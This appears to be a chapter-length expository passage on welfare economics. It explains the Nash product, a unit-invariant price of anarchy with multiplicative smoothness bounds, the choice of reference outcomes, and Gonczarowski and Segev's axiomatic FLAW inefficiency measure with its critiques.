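Nash introduced the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people. They can agree on any outcome in some set, including lotteries, and they get a disagreement outcome if they don't. He required the agreement to be Pareto efficient, to treat the two alike if their positions are identical, and not to depend on the units and zeros of their utilities. He also required it to stay the same if we remove options the two would not have chosen. The only rule that meets these requirements is to maximise the product of the two gains.

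The proof uses units in which the agreement with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and otherwise the one with gains of 1 each, would raise the product above 1. If the two people could choose any pair of gains with a total of at most 2, their positions would be identical, so they would have to gain 1 each. Removing the pairs that are not available does not change this result.

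*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) explains that when people divide money, the rule first gives each person what they would have had without an agreement and then splits the surplus equally. If Ana and Ben can share 100 euros, and without an agreement Ana would have 20 and Ben nothing, the product of their gains, (a − 20)(100 − a), is highest when Ana's share a is 60, so each of them gains 40.

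In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned Nash's solution into a ranking of outcomes for a society of any size. Their reference outcome is one of the worst states imaginable for everybody, rather than a failed negotiation. Kaneko and Nakamura suggest imagining that "all the members of the society die" (quoted in Gonczarowski and Segev).

### What one reference outcome adds

Sen's conditions lead to a dictator partly because they require the ranking of x and y to depend only on utilities at x and y. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that the Nash product becomes possible if the ranking may also depend on utilities at one fixed reference outcome. The reference outcome provides the third reading we lacked when we had only two temperatures from an unfamiliar thermometer.

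We can see in four steps why the rule has to be a product:

1. Set everybody's utility at the reference outcome to 0. The ranking of x and y can now depend only on people's gains at x and y.
2. Multiplying all of Ana's gains by the same positive number must not change the ranking, and the same goes for Ben's. So only the quotients g_i(x)/g_i(y) can matter.
3. If society is indifferent when Ana's gain doubles and Ben's falls to a third, it must be indifferent to this change from any starting point. Repeating the change quadruples Ana's gain and cuts Ben's to a ninth, and society must be indifferent to that too.
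4. On a logarithmic scale, these repeated changes are equal steps along a straight line. If small changes in utility cannot cause jumps in the ranking, society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of logarithms.

A weighted sum of logarithms gives the same ranking as the product g_1^c_1 × … × g_n^c_n, where c_i is person i's weight. If society treats everyone alike, the weights are equal, and doubling Ana's gain exactly offsets halving Ben's.

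Hammond (2021), in *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem*, found a counterexample to one of Roberts's more general theorems and corrected its continuity condition. The correction does not undermine the case for multiplying gains. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, prove that the corrected condition holds automatically if adding a different constant to each person's utilities leaves the ranking unchanged.

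In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest using unequal exponents to represent investment shares, priority rights or the number of people a participant acts for.

### An invariant price of anarchy

In their 2026 paper, Shilov and colleagues divide the highest Nash product of any outcome by the lowest at any equilibrium. They illustrate the advantage of this ratio with two players who each gain 2 in equilibrium and could each gain 3. Adding the gains gives a price of anarchy of 6/4 = 3/2. If we triple the first player's payoffs, the equilibrium total becomes 6 + 2 = 8, and the highest total becomes 13, at a different outcome. The price of anarchy is then 13/8, although neither player's preferences have changed. The Nash ratio stays at 9/4 because both products triple, from 9 to 27 and from 4 to 12.

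In 2025, Shilov and colleagues defined an invariant price of anarchy for traffic. Their reference point is each traveller's reservation cost, the cost at which that person would give up the trip. A traveller's gain is the reservation cost minus the actual cost of the trip. A delay outside the network, like the access road in the earlier example, raises both costs by the same amount and so cancels out. The planner multiplies the gains if travellers' units are not comparable. If the units are comparable, the planner can also add the gains or look only at the smallest. The earlier example of two travellers and a toll used this method.

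Shilov and colleagues also tried all three versions on a simplified network of Zurich's roads, with 188 nodes and 525 road links. The 14,178 trips come from a simulation of one day's travel, calibrated with Swiss population data. Business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers weigh time against money differently. Travel time on a link rises steeply with traffic and is 15 per cent longer at full capacity than on an empty road. For a range of tolls, they compared the equilibrium, in which all travellers choose the route they prefer given the traffic and tolls, with the best assignment of routes on each measure.

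As the toll rose from zero, the price of anarchy tended to rise at first and then fall. When gains were summed, traffic was least efficient at a toll of about 0.00016 Swiss francs per kilometre. When only the worst-off group counted, it was least efficient at about 0.00022 francs. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs made traffic substantially more efficient by the sum of gains, but not by the other two measures. Judged by the worst-off group, no toll in the tested range was better than having none.

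The study shows that the choice of measure can decide whether a toll looks worthwhile, but its numbers call for caution. At 0.0006 francs per kilometre, a ten-kilometre trip would cost less than one centime, which is hardly enough to change anyone's route, so the printed unit may be a mistake. Shilov and colleagues also assume that travellers have no convenient alternative to their trip and therefore set high reservation costs, which push the ratios towards 1. Although they describe their product as weighted by demand, the number of travellers in each group cancels in their formula for the ratio, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

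### Additive smoothness

The standard method of proving an inefficiency bound for a whole class of games is called smoothness. Let s be any combination of the players' actions and s′ any other, and let W be the sum of gains. For each player, we calculate the gain from switching alone from s to that player's action in s′. A game is smooth for the numbers λ > 0 and μ ≥ 0 if, for every s and s′,

sum of the gains from switching alone ≥ λW(s′) − μW(s)

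Now let s be an equilibrium and s′ the best outcome. No player benefits from switching alone, so W(s) is at least as large as the left-hand side. It follows that W(s) ≥ λW(s′) − μW(s), and rearranging gives

W(s′) / W(s) ≤ (1 + μ) / λ

In the game between Row and Column, with gains measured from 0, let s be mutual defection and s′ mutual cooperation. A player who switches to cooperating alone gets 0, so the condition is 0 ≥ 6λ − 2μ, which means μ must be at least 3λ. No other pair of outcomes gives a stricter condition. The bound is therefore 3 + 1/λ, which approaches 3 as λ grows. If we triple Row's payoffs, the same method cannot prove a bound below 3.75, so the proof depends on the units, as the measure does.

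Smoothness is popular because its bounds also cover coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over the players' combined actions under which no player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. Players don't have to work out an equilibrium for their average play to approach the set of these distributions. They only need to play repeatedly and each learn to do at least as well, in the long run, as the best fixed action would have done. The proof extends to these distributions because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

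### Multiplicative smoothness

To get a bound that doesn't depend on units, Shilov and colleagues replace the sums with products. Let G be the weighted geometric mean of the gains, which is a Nash product whose exponents add up to 1. With two players who count equally, G is the square root of the product of their gains. A game is multiplicatively smooth for the numbers L ≥ 1 and t, with t above 0 and at most 1, if for every s and s′

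geometric mean of the gains from switching alone ≥ (1/L) × G(s′)^t × G(s)^(1−t)

The exponents t and 1 − t add up to 1, so rescaling a player's payoffs multiplies both sides by the same factor. At an equilibrium s, G(s) is at least as large as the left-hand side. Dividing by G(s)^(1−t) then gives

G(s′) / G(s) ≤ L^(1/t)

This bound covers Nash equilibria in which players do not randomise. For t = 1, Shilov and colleagues prove that the bound L also covers coarse correlated equilibria. They evaluate a random outcome by averaging each player's gains and then taking the geometric mean of those averages. This value is never less than the average of the geometric means, but they compare it with the best outcome that does not involve chance. If two friends can choose between gains of 4 and 1 or gains of 1 and 4, the geometric mean is 2 either way, but a coin toss gives each an expected gain of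 2.5, so its geometric mean is 2.5.

The method requires positive gains, so in our game we need a reference outcome worse than 0 for both players, say −1 for each. The geometric mean of the players' gains is 4 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection, so the true ratio is 2. A player who switches alone from mutual defection to cooperation has a gain of only 1 over the reference outcome. With t = 1, the condition becomes 1 ≥ 4/L, so the bound is 4. A smaller t gives a higher bound. The bound is the same in any units, but it is twice the true ratio.

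Shilov and colleagues also prove a bound for a class of games in which each player chooses one of several resources, such as wireless channels, and gets less from it the more crowded it is. The reference outcome is to get no resource at all. Suppose that making a resource c times as crowded never divides its users' gains by more than c^p. For equal players, the proof is as follows:

1. Say k players use a channel in equilibrium, and the best plan would assign o players to it. A player who switches to it alone finds at most k + o users, which is 1 + k/o times as many as planned. The gain from switching is therefore at least the planned gain divided by (1 + k/o)^p.
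2. Averaged over all players, 1 + k/o is at most 2, because the k's cannot add up to more than the number of players. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average.
3. The geometric mean of the gains from switching alone is therefore at least the planned geometric mean divided by 2^p.

The price of anarchy is then at most 2^p, including for coarse correlated equilibria. If each channel divides a fixed capacity equally among its users, p is 1, and the geometric mean of their speeds is at least half the best possible. Vittorio Bilò and colleagues had obtained the same figure for the costs of load balancing, but Shilov and colleagues' result for gains also covers learning players.

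### Choosing the reference outcome

All these results take the reference outcome as given, and the choice matters a great deal. In our game, no cell of the table gives both players 0, so even the 9 we started with relies on an outcome from outside the game. Other reference outcomes give other ratios:

| Payoffs at the reference outcome | Gains under mutual cooperation | Gains under mutual defection | Ratio of products | Ratio of geometric means |
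|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100, −100 | 103, 103 | 101, 101 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| −1, −1 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 2.1, 2.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 441 | 21 |

As the reference payoffs approach (1, 1), the ratio grows without limit. In the last row, we have to exclude outcomes where only one player defects, since the other player would be worse off than at the reference outcome.

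We also got the figures 1.02, 3 and 21 when we shifted the zero point of the players' scales, but then we had no reason to choose one zero over another. We can at least describe a reference outcome and argue about it, and once we have chosen it, relabelling the payoffs has no effect.

The choice of reference outcome can also change which outcome is best. Suppose the reference outcome is a fire that would leave Row with −10 and Column with 0. The product of the gains is then 13 × 3 = 39 if both cooperate and 10 × 5 = 50 if only Column defects. Column defecting alone is therefore the best outcome, because Row would lose more than Column in the fire. The product at equilibrium is 11 × 1 = 11, so the price of anarchy is 50/11, or about 4.5.

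Hall and colleagues reply that engineering applications usually have a suitable benchmark, such as a fallback policy, minimal service or performance during a failure. One of their examples is a power grid that cannot accept all the electricity from its customers' solar panels. The natural benchmark is the worst case, in which the grid accepts nothing from anyone, and the operator can maximise the product of the amounts it accepts from each customer. This works even if the operator doesn't know how much a lost kilowatt-hour costs each customer.

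That answer works well for solar panels but is less convincing for roads. In their paper on aggregating costs, Shilov and colleagues suggest the equilibrium without traffic control as the natural reference for commuters, because they would return to it if negotiations over a new policy failed. In the Zurich study, the reference is the cost at which travellers would stay at home. Both choices are reasonable, but only the second can yield a price of anarchy. If the equilibrium is the reference, everybody's gain there is zero, so in our game we would have to divide 2 × 2 by 0 × 0.

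An election for mayor is harder still. If we measure each voter's gain from their least favourite candidate, and every candidate is somebody's last choice, then every product is zero and we cannot compare the candidates. Using Kaneko and Nakamura's universal catastrophe as the reference outcome avoids the zeros, but then the ratio depends on how voters would gamble with their lives. Gonczarowski and Segev consider it an advantage that their measure needs no reference outcome.

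### When fairness matters too

When gains are measured from payoffs of (0, 0), the Nash product ranks mutual defection above a lone defection, by 1 to 0. The sum ranks the lone defection higher, by 5 to 2. For a given total, the product is largest when gains are equal, so a high Nash ratio can result from inequality as well as waste. If two people share 10 euros and money is their utility, an equal split has a product of 25, and a split of 9 and 1 has a product of 9. The ratio is about 2.8, although no money has been lost.

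Someone who wants to measure efficiency alone should therefore not use the product without further explanation. For a planner who also cares about fairness, this sensitivity is a reason to use it, and *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* recommends it on these grounds. The product is also safer than a pure measure of inequality because, when all gains are positive, it always rises if somebody gains and nobody loses. By contrast, Hall and colleagues point out that the Gini index, a common inequality measure, rates costs of 3 and 3 as better than costs of 1 and 2, although both people are worse off.

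*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) connects the product to envy. Suppose we set the utility of receiving nothing to zero and divide indivisible goods by maximising a continuous, increasing function of people's utilities. We want to guarantee that nobody would prefer another person's bundle once we removed a fixed number of goods from it. As long as everyone can receive something they value, only functions that rank positive utilities by their product can guarantee this.

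But the product is fair only in a sense that ignores how much people need what they receive. Shilov and colleagues consider farmers who share irrigation water. The reference outcome is no water, and the exponents are the farmers' water rights. If farmer i gains q_i from each unit of water, q_i cancels just as a unit of utility does, so everyone gets water in proportion to their rights. Two farmers with equal rights each get half, even if one gains ten times as much from every litre. Maximizing the sum of their gains would give that farmer all the water. Equal shares seem fair if the difference comes from a more profitable crop, but less fair if one family is growing its own food.

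### A ranking without a number

Even with an agreed reference outcome, Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms determine only a ranking, as Gonczarowski and Segev object. We saw the same problem with relative utilitarianism. The result about envy also has this limitation, since it allows any increasing function of the product. With (0, 0) as the reference, the price of anarchy in our game is 9 for the product, 3 for the geometric mean and 81 for the square of the product. Relabelling the players' utilities changes none of these figures, so each formula passes the meaningfulness test once we have specified it, and we can't use the test to choose between them.

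The difference grows with the number of people. Suppose 10,000 voters in an election all prefer the losing candidate, and each voter's gain under the winner, measured from an outcome in which everyone dies, is 99.9 per cent of what it would have been under the loser. The ratio of geometric means is 1.001, so the loss looks negligible, but the ratio of products is about 22,000.

Shilov and colleagues call the weighted product a canonical representative of the ranking, but this choice is a convention that doesn't follow from the axioms. They also apply it inconsistently. The exponents in their formal definition add up to 1, so the price of anarchy in their example should be 3/2, the square root of the 9/4 they give. Their bound of 2^p uses the formal definition. For ten equal players and p = 1, it limits the ratio of geometric means to 2 but the ratio of products only to 2^10 = 1,024. They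 accept that we cannot fully understand the true loss from decentralised decisions without comparing utilities between people.

One reason to prefer the geometric mean is that its ratio has a direct interpretation. A ratio of 3 means that tripling everybody's equilibrium gain would produce an outcome that society considers as good as the best one available. The ratio is also at least as large as any factor by which everybody's gain from the reference outcome could be multiplied at once, because tripling every gain triples the geometric mean. The product has no such interpretation, since it gives a ratio of 9 for a game in which neither player could gain nine times as much. But Roberts's conditions do not require reporting the 3 rather than the 9, and the 3 is still a multiple of gains measured from the reference outcome we chose.

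## Deriving an inefficiency measure from preferences alone

Using a reference outcome makes a ratio independent of each person's unit and zero, but someone has to choose the outcome, and the axioms still don't determine which function of the gains to report. Gonczarowski and Segev tried to remove both choices. In *Quantifying Inefficiency* (first posted in 2024 and since revised), they compute a measure called Frontier-normalized Loss in Average Welfare (FLAW) using only people's preferences over lotteries.

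### Calculating FLAW

Start with any vNM utility function for each of n people.

1. Find person i's highest and lowest utility on the Pareto frontier, u_i^max and u_i^min.
2. Rescale each person's utilities so that these two values become 1 and 0, and average across people:

V(x) = (1/n) × Σ_i [u_i(x) − u_i^min] / [u_i^max − u_i^min]

3. Subtract this from the highest average that any outcome reaches:

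FLAW(x) = max V − V(x)

As on the unit-range scale, relabelling anyone's utilities as au + b changes nothing.

In the game between Row and Column, the Pareto frontier runs from the outcome where only Row defects, through mutual cooperation, to the outcome where only Column defects. Each player's payoffs on the frontier range from 0 to 5, so we divide every payoff by 5.

| Outcome | Row, rescaled | Column, rescaled | Average | FLAW |
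|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only Column defects | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only Row defects | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The equilibrium has a FLAW of 0.4, which means that, on average, the players lose 40 per cent of the distance between their worst and best efficient outcomes. For a game with several equilibria, Gonczarowski and Segev suggest reporting the highest FLAW at any of them as a substitute for the price of anarchy.

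Adding back the sabotage option, which gives Row −15 and Column 0, leaves the FLAW at equilibrium at 0.4. Both players do better when only Column defects than under sabotage, so sabotage is not on the frontier and the players' ranges stay the same. Sabotage has a FLAW of 2.1 because Row's rescaled utility there is −3. Only efficient outcomes, and lotteries over them, are sure to have a FLAW of at most 1.

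Adding an outcome on the frontier does change the FLAW. Suppose the players could also sign a contract that gives Row 20 and Column 0. It needs both signatures, and Column would never sign, since defecting gives Column at least 1. The equilibrium payoffs are still 1 each, but Row's payoffs now range from 0 to 20. The average at equilibrium is (0.05 + 0.2)/2 = 0.125, and the highest average is 0.5, so the FLAW falls to 0.375.

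This fall is odd, because the contract raises the highest total payoff available to the players. In the original units, the price of anarchy would rise from 3 to 20/2 = 10. FLAW falls because each of Row's original units now counts for only a quarter as much. Mutual cooperation is also no longer efficient, since a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of the contract and an 80 per cent chance of Column's lone defection gives each player 4. But the effect on FLAW at equilibrium is limited, since it stays between 1/3 and 0.4 for any contract that pays Row more than 5.

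### Six axioms

Many other formulas are also unchanged by relabelling. The argument for FLAW is that, up to a choice of unit, only FLAW satisfies six axioms. A problem C consists of at least two people, a finite set of outcomes and each person's preferences over lotteries on those outcomes. An inefficiency function I assigns a number I(C, x) ≥ 0 to every outcome or lottery x in every problem C.

1. Pareto monotonicity: if everyone likes x at least as much as y, then I(C, x) ≤ I(C, y). If somebody also strictly prefers x, then I(C, x) < I(C, y).
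2. Anonymity: if C_π is the same problem with the people listed in a different order, then I(C_π, x) = I(C, x).
3. Expected inefficiency: the inefficiency of a lottery is the expected inefficiency of its result, so I(C, αx + (1 − α)y) = αI(C, x) + (1 − α)I(C, y).
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: let C′ be what is left of C after we remove some outcomes. If everyone's best outcome is as good as before, and everyone's worst outcome on the Pareto frontier is too, then I(C′, x) − I(C′, y) = I(C, x) − I(C, y) for all x and y that remain.
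5. Population-size stability: let C^k be k copies of C side by side, with different people in each copy and no effects between copies. Then I(C^k, (x, …, x)) − I(C^k, (y, …, y)) = I(C, x) − I(C, y).
6. Feasibility: every problem has an outcome or lottery x with I(C, x) = 0.

The usual independence axiom requires only that the order of x and y stay the same when other outcomes are removed. This version requires the size of the difference between them to stay the same, because the numbers are meant to represent more than order. The two points in the axiom come from work on bargaining by Alvin Roth, who in 1977 called them the ideal point and the point of minimal expectations.

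Population-size stability makes inefficiency a per-person amount. If two identical villages waste the same share of their food, the pair is as inefficient as either village alone. The first version of the paper had seven axioms, including one about irrelevant preferences that the revision no longer needs.

### Why only FLAW satisfies them

The theorem is that I satisfies all six axioms if and only if there is a constant c > 0 with

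I(C, x) = c × FLAW(C, x)

for every problem and every outcome. We may choose c freely, much as we may choose between minutes and hours, but it must be the same in all problems. The proof goes through six lemmas and a final step:

1. By Pareto monotonicity, two lotteries that everyone finds equally good have the same inefficiency. Only people's utilities can matter.
2. Call an outcome dominated if some lottery over the remaining outcomes is at least as good for everybody. Removing dominated outcomes leaves both points in axiom 4 where they were, so differences in inefficiency stay the same. Something with zero inefficiency also remains, so the levels stay the same too.
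3. It follows that renaming the outcomes changes nothing.
4. By expected inefficiency, I is a linear function of people's utilities plus a constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Pareto monotonicity lets us give everyone a positive weight, and feasibility sets the minimum to zero. So I(C, x) is the highest available weighted sum of utilities minus the weighted sum at x. The weights may still vary from problem to problem.
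5. To fix the weights, take a template with one outcome for each person, which gives that person 1 and everybody else 0, and one further outcome that gives everybody 0. We can add this template to any other problem by matching 1 with each person's best outcome and 0 with their worst efficient one. The added outcomes are all dominated, so they change nothing in the original problem. By axiom 4, a person's weight must then be the same in the original problem as in the template.
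6. Swapping two people in the template gives the same template, so by anonymity their weights are equal. This leaves one constant for each number of people.
7. Two copies of the template for n people and n copies of the template for two people both contain 2n people, so one constant applies to both. By population-size stability, the constants for n people and for two people must both equal it.

In our game, the template consists of the payoffs (5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0). Only (0, 0) is new, and it is dominated. Moving from (0, 0) to (5, 0) must reduce inefficiency by as much as moving from (0, 0) to (0, 5), so Row's range counts as much as Column's.

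Gonczarowski and Segev also show that we can't drop any of the axioms. The function 1 + FLAW violates only feasibility, and 2^n × FLAW violates only population-size stability. To violate only axiom 4, they multiply FLAW by the product of the distinct primes that divide the number of outcomes, which is 6 for a problem with 12 outcomes. Copying a problem k times raises the number of outcomes to the power k but introduces no new primes, so population-size stability still holds. All three functions rank the outcomes of any one problem exactly as FLAW does, but the axioms exclude them. The axioms therefore determine more than a ranking, unlike the arguments for relative utilitarianism and the Nash product.

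### What "half as inefficient" means

Because the constant c is arbitrary, a FLAW of 0.4 means little by itself. Ratios of FLAWs do not depend on c, and we can express them with lotteries, as we did for Ana's holidays. If x has α times the FLAW of y, with α at most 1, then FLAW ranks x for certain equal to a lottery that gives y with probability α and the best outcome with probability 1 − α. For example, Column's lone defection is a quarter as inefficient as mutual defection, so it is exactly as good for society as a 25 per cent chance of mutual defection and a 75 per cent chance of mutual cooperation.

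To compare outcomes from different problems, Gonczarowski and Segev combine the problems into one. Suppose Ana and Ben are planning an evening. A film gives them utilities of 1 and 0, a play gives them 0 and 1, and staying at home gives them 0.3 each. The highest average utility is 0.5 and staying at home averages 0.3, so staying at home has a FLAW of 0.2, half that of mutual defection in our game.

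Now imagine two people who face both problems, one in the place of Row and Ana and the other in the place of Column and Ben. Each finds the best outcomes of the two problems equally good, and likewise the worst efficient outcomes. The combined problem contains these two lotteries:

- a 2/3 chance of staying at home and a 1/3 chance of mutual cooperation
- a 2/3 chance of the film and a 1/3 chance of mutual defection

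Both have an average rescaled utility of 0.4, so society is indifferent between them. Losing the evening is half as bad as losing the benefits of cooperation, in the sense that society would accept twice the chance of losing the evening to avoid a given chance of losing those benefits.

We cannot combine some pairs of problems in this way, because outcomes from one would change the frontier of the other. In that case, we can compare each with a suitable third problem. If one problem has two people and the other has three, we take three copies of the first and two of the second, so that both have six people.

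The method gives cross-problem ratios a definite but narrow meaning. The combined problem sets the value of the best payoff in the game equal to that of Ana's film, although nobody asked Row to compare them. By construction, a quarrel over a parking space therefore has the same stakes as one over a hospital bed.

FLAW can also be very large when people hardly disagree. Suppose two friends want to meet but have different favourite cafés. Each has utility 1 for meeting at their favourite, 0.5 for meeting at the other and 0 for missing each other. Missing each other has a FLAW of 1.5. If meeting at the other café is worth 0.99 instead of 0.5, that FLAW rises to 99.5, though the friends lose almost the same thing as before. It rises because the unit is the range of each friend's utility over efficient outcomes, which has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01. If both friends preferred the same café, the range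 would be zero and FLAW would be undefined. The revised paper excludes problems in which anyone is indifferent among all efficient outcomes.

### Allocating objects without money

Gonczarowski and Segev apply FLAW to random serial dictatorship, in which people take turns, in a random order, choosing from the remaining objects. No resulting assignment can be changed to make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off, but the lottery over assignments can still be inefficient. They therefore measure FLAW before anyone knows the order.

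Suppose ten people rank ten flats in the same order. Person 1 cares only about the top flat, person 2 is almost equally happy with either of the top two, person 3 with any of the top three, and so on. Since their rankings are identical, each has a 10 per cent chance of each flat. If person 1 traded their chances of flats 2 and 3 for person 3's chances of flats 1 and 10, each would be about 10 percentage points more likely to get a flat they like.

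This example also limits what any other method that uses only rankings can achieve. Ten identical rankings don't show who is easy to please, so person i has about an i/10 chance of a satisfactory flat. Person 10 likes all the flats almost equally, but rescaling stretches the small differences to the full range from 0 to 1, so person 10 gets 0.5 on average. The total is 5. Giving flat 1 to person 1, flat 2 to person 2 and so on would bring the total to 9, so the FLAW is (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4. With n people, the FLAW is 1/2 − 1/n. A method that favours some people over others does no better in its worst case, because we can reassign the same ten sets of preferences among the people so that the favouritism does not help.

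Gonczarowski and Segev prove the upper bound by adapting the proof by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues. They first show that the worst loss on FLAW's scale is no larger than the worst loss when each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 over all flats. They then show that we only need to consider people who value each flat at almost 0 or almost 1.

Suppose the best assignment would satisfy k of the n people. While the random choosing goes on, count the people among these k who are still waiting and whose intended flat is still free. Each choice lowers the count by at most two, for the person choosing and for the person whose flat they take. After l choices, at least k − 2l such people remain among the n − l who are waiting. The next person to choose is therefore satisfied with a probability of at least

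(k − 2l) / (n − l)

Comparing the sum of these probabilities with k shows that the loss is largest when k = n. In that case, random serial dictatorship satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ln 2 (about 31 per cent) of the people, so its FLAW is at most ln 2 (about 0.693) for any number of people.

The worst-case FLAW of every method based on rankings approaches or exceeds 1/2 as n grows, compared with 0.693 for random serial dictatorship. Switching from random serial dictatorship to another such method can therefore reduce the worst-case FLAW by at most about 28 per cent.

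This compares methods with each other and does not show that random serial dictatorship comes close to the best assignment. Its FLAW could never exceed 1, because all its assignments are efficient, so a guarantee of 0.693 rules out only the top 31 per cent of the scale. The example also shows that the loss can come close to 0.5. Gonczarowski and Segev call the method approximately efficient, which is a generous description because the average person may lose nearly half of their range. They did not try to tighten the bound and leave this as an open problem.

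The theorem also does not cover methods that ask people for more than a ranking. In the example, we could find the best assignment by asking people how many flats would satisfy them, but person 5 might then pretend that only their top choice would.

FLAW can be small even when the welfare ratio shows a large loss. In the earlier example with 100 flats, random serial dictatorship achieved a total of 1.9 out of a possible 10, a loss of 81 per cent. Everyone ranked the flats in the same order, so every assignment was efficient and FLAW uses the same 0-to-1 scale. The FLAW is (10 − 1.9)/100, or about 0.08. This is small because FLAW averages the loss over all 100 people, 90 of whom would get almost nothing even under the best assignment. For the same reason, the guarantee for FLAW does not weaken as n grows, while the one for the ratio does.

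Calculating the FLAW of an actual assignment requires each person's worst efficient object. Deciding whether some efficient assignment gives an arbitrary person an arbitrary object is computationally intractable, but finding a person's worst efficient object is easy. For Ana, the algorithm starts with her least favourite flat and checks whether everyone else could receive a flat they prefer to it. If not, it moves up her list until the answer is yes.

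### Where the comparison between people comes from

Gonczarowski and Segev stress that they assume no comparison of utilities from outside the model. FLAW nevertheless adds Row's rescaled utilities to Column's, which requires a comparison. Axiom 4 provides the basis for it by specifying the two points that fix each person's scale. Together with anonymity, the axiom makes the distance between those points count equally for everyone.

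We can see how much depends on this by changing one phrase. Suppose axiom 4 applied when everyone's worst outcome of all, instead of their worst efficient outcome, stayed as good as before. In a footnote, Gonczarowski and Segev report that a similar proof then leads to relative utilitarianism, again with a unique index up to its unit. The other five axioms are the same. In our game, the two indices are:

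| Outcome added to the game | FLAW at equilibrium | Index from the changed axiom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sabotage (−15, 0) | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| Contract (20, 0) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

FLAW's version seems better here, since sabotage should not affect how we judge mutual defection. But Pearce's kindergarten example counts against it. On FLAW's scale, the average is 4/5 if four children get an extra toy each and 1/5 if the fifth gets life-saving treatment, so saving the child has a FLAW of 0.6. Relative utilitarianism favoured the treatment once we added outcomes in which one of the other children dies. Adding them does not change the FLAW, because it ignores dominated outcomes, and these are dominated as long as nobody gains from them. FLAW therefore leaves out the information that a toy matters less than a life, for the same reason that it leaves out sabotage.

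A weaker version of axiom 4 would not avoid the choice either. If the axiom applied only when all three points (the best, the worst efficient and the worst of all) stayed the same, both indices would satisfy it, and the theorem would no longer single out one measure. If the axiom applied whatever happened to these points, then by Sen's theorem there would have to be a dictator, which anonymity excludes. Gonczarowski and Segev accept that their axioms are open to debate and that changing one could lead to a very different measure. They do not claim that their axioms are the best possible.

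### Diamond's coin toss

The expected inefficiency axiom has a longer history of criticism, because Harsanyi's theorem relies on a similar assumption. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) sets out an objection that Peter Diamond raised in 1967. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If society is indifferent about which of them gets the good, the axiom implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as giving it to A. Many people would prefer the toss because it gives B a chance, which Diamond called a "fair shake". *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses the example of a donated kidney and two patients with equal claims to it.

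The objection applies directly to the flats. If everyone has the same preferences over them, including over lotteries, every assignment has a FLAW of zero. By this measure, letting people choose in alphabetical order is then as good as drawing the order at random, even though fairness is a large part of the reason for using a random order.

Gonczarowski and Segev agree that the axiom leaves out fairness of this kind and regard this as an advantage, since they want to measure how much a society loses overall, not how the loss is divided among people. This position is consistent, but it means that a planner who cares about fairness needs a second measure and cannot simply choose the outcome with the lowest FLAW. The axiom also lets people's attitudes to risk affect the result, which Arrow had objected to. On this point they cite Dhillon and Mertens, who argued that such criticism matters less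 for a measure used in policy discussions than for a voting rule.

Harsanyi defended the axiom more strongly, arguing in 1975 that we should follow "higher standards of rationality" when we act for society than in our private affairs. Sen replied that he did not believe a higher standard meant this axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) argues that Harsanyi's assumption is hardly a higher standard, because it prevents society from being more cautious about risk than its members are.

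The philosopher John Broome suggested keeping the axiom and describing the outcomes more fully. Getting the kidney after a fair draw would then be a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but point out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether we can do so without contradiction. For FLAW, every new outcome could also change the Pareto frontier, and so everyone's scale.

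The alternative is to give up the axiom, as Epstein and Segal do. They assume that if society is indifferent between two options but people disagree about which is better, society strictly prefers an even coin toss between the two. They show that, with some further conditions, welfare must be a quadratic function of people's utilities.

Gonczarowski and Segev give an example of a measure that satisfies all their axioms except expected inefficiency. It squares each person's distance from their best outcome in rescaled utility, averages the squares, and subtracts the lowest average available. In our game, either lone defection then has an inefficiency of 0.34 and a coin toss between the two has 0.09, while both have 0.1 under FLAW. Someone who shares Diamond's intuition may prefer the squared measure, but would have to accept that inefficiency almost quadruples when the coin lands, whichever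 side comes up.
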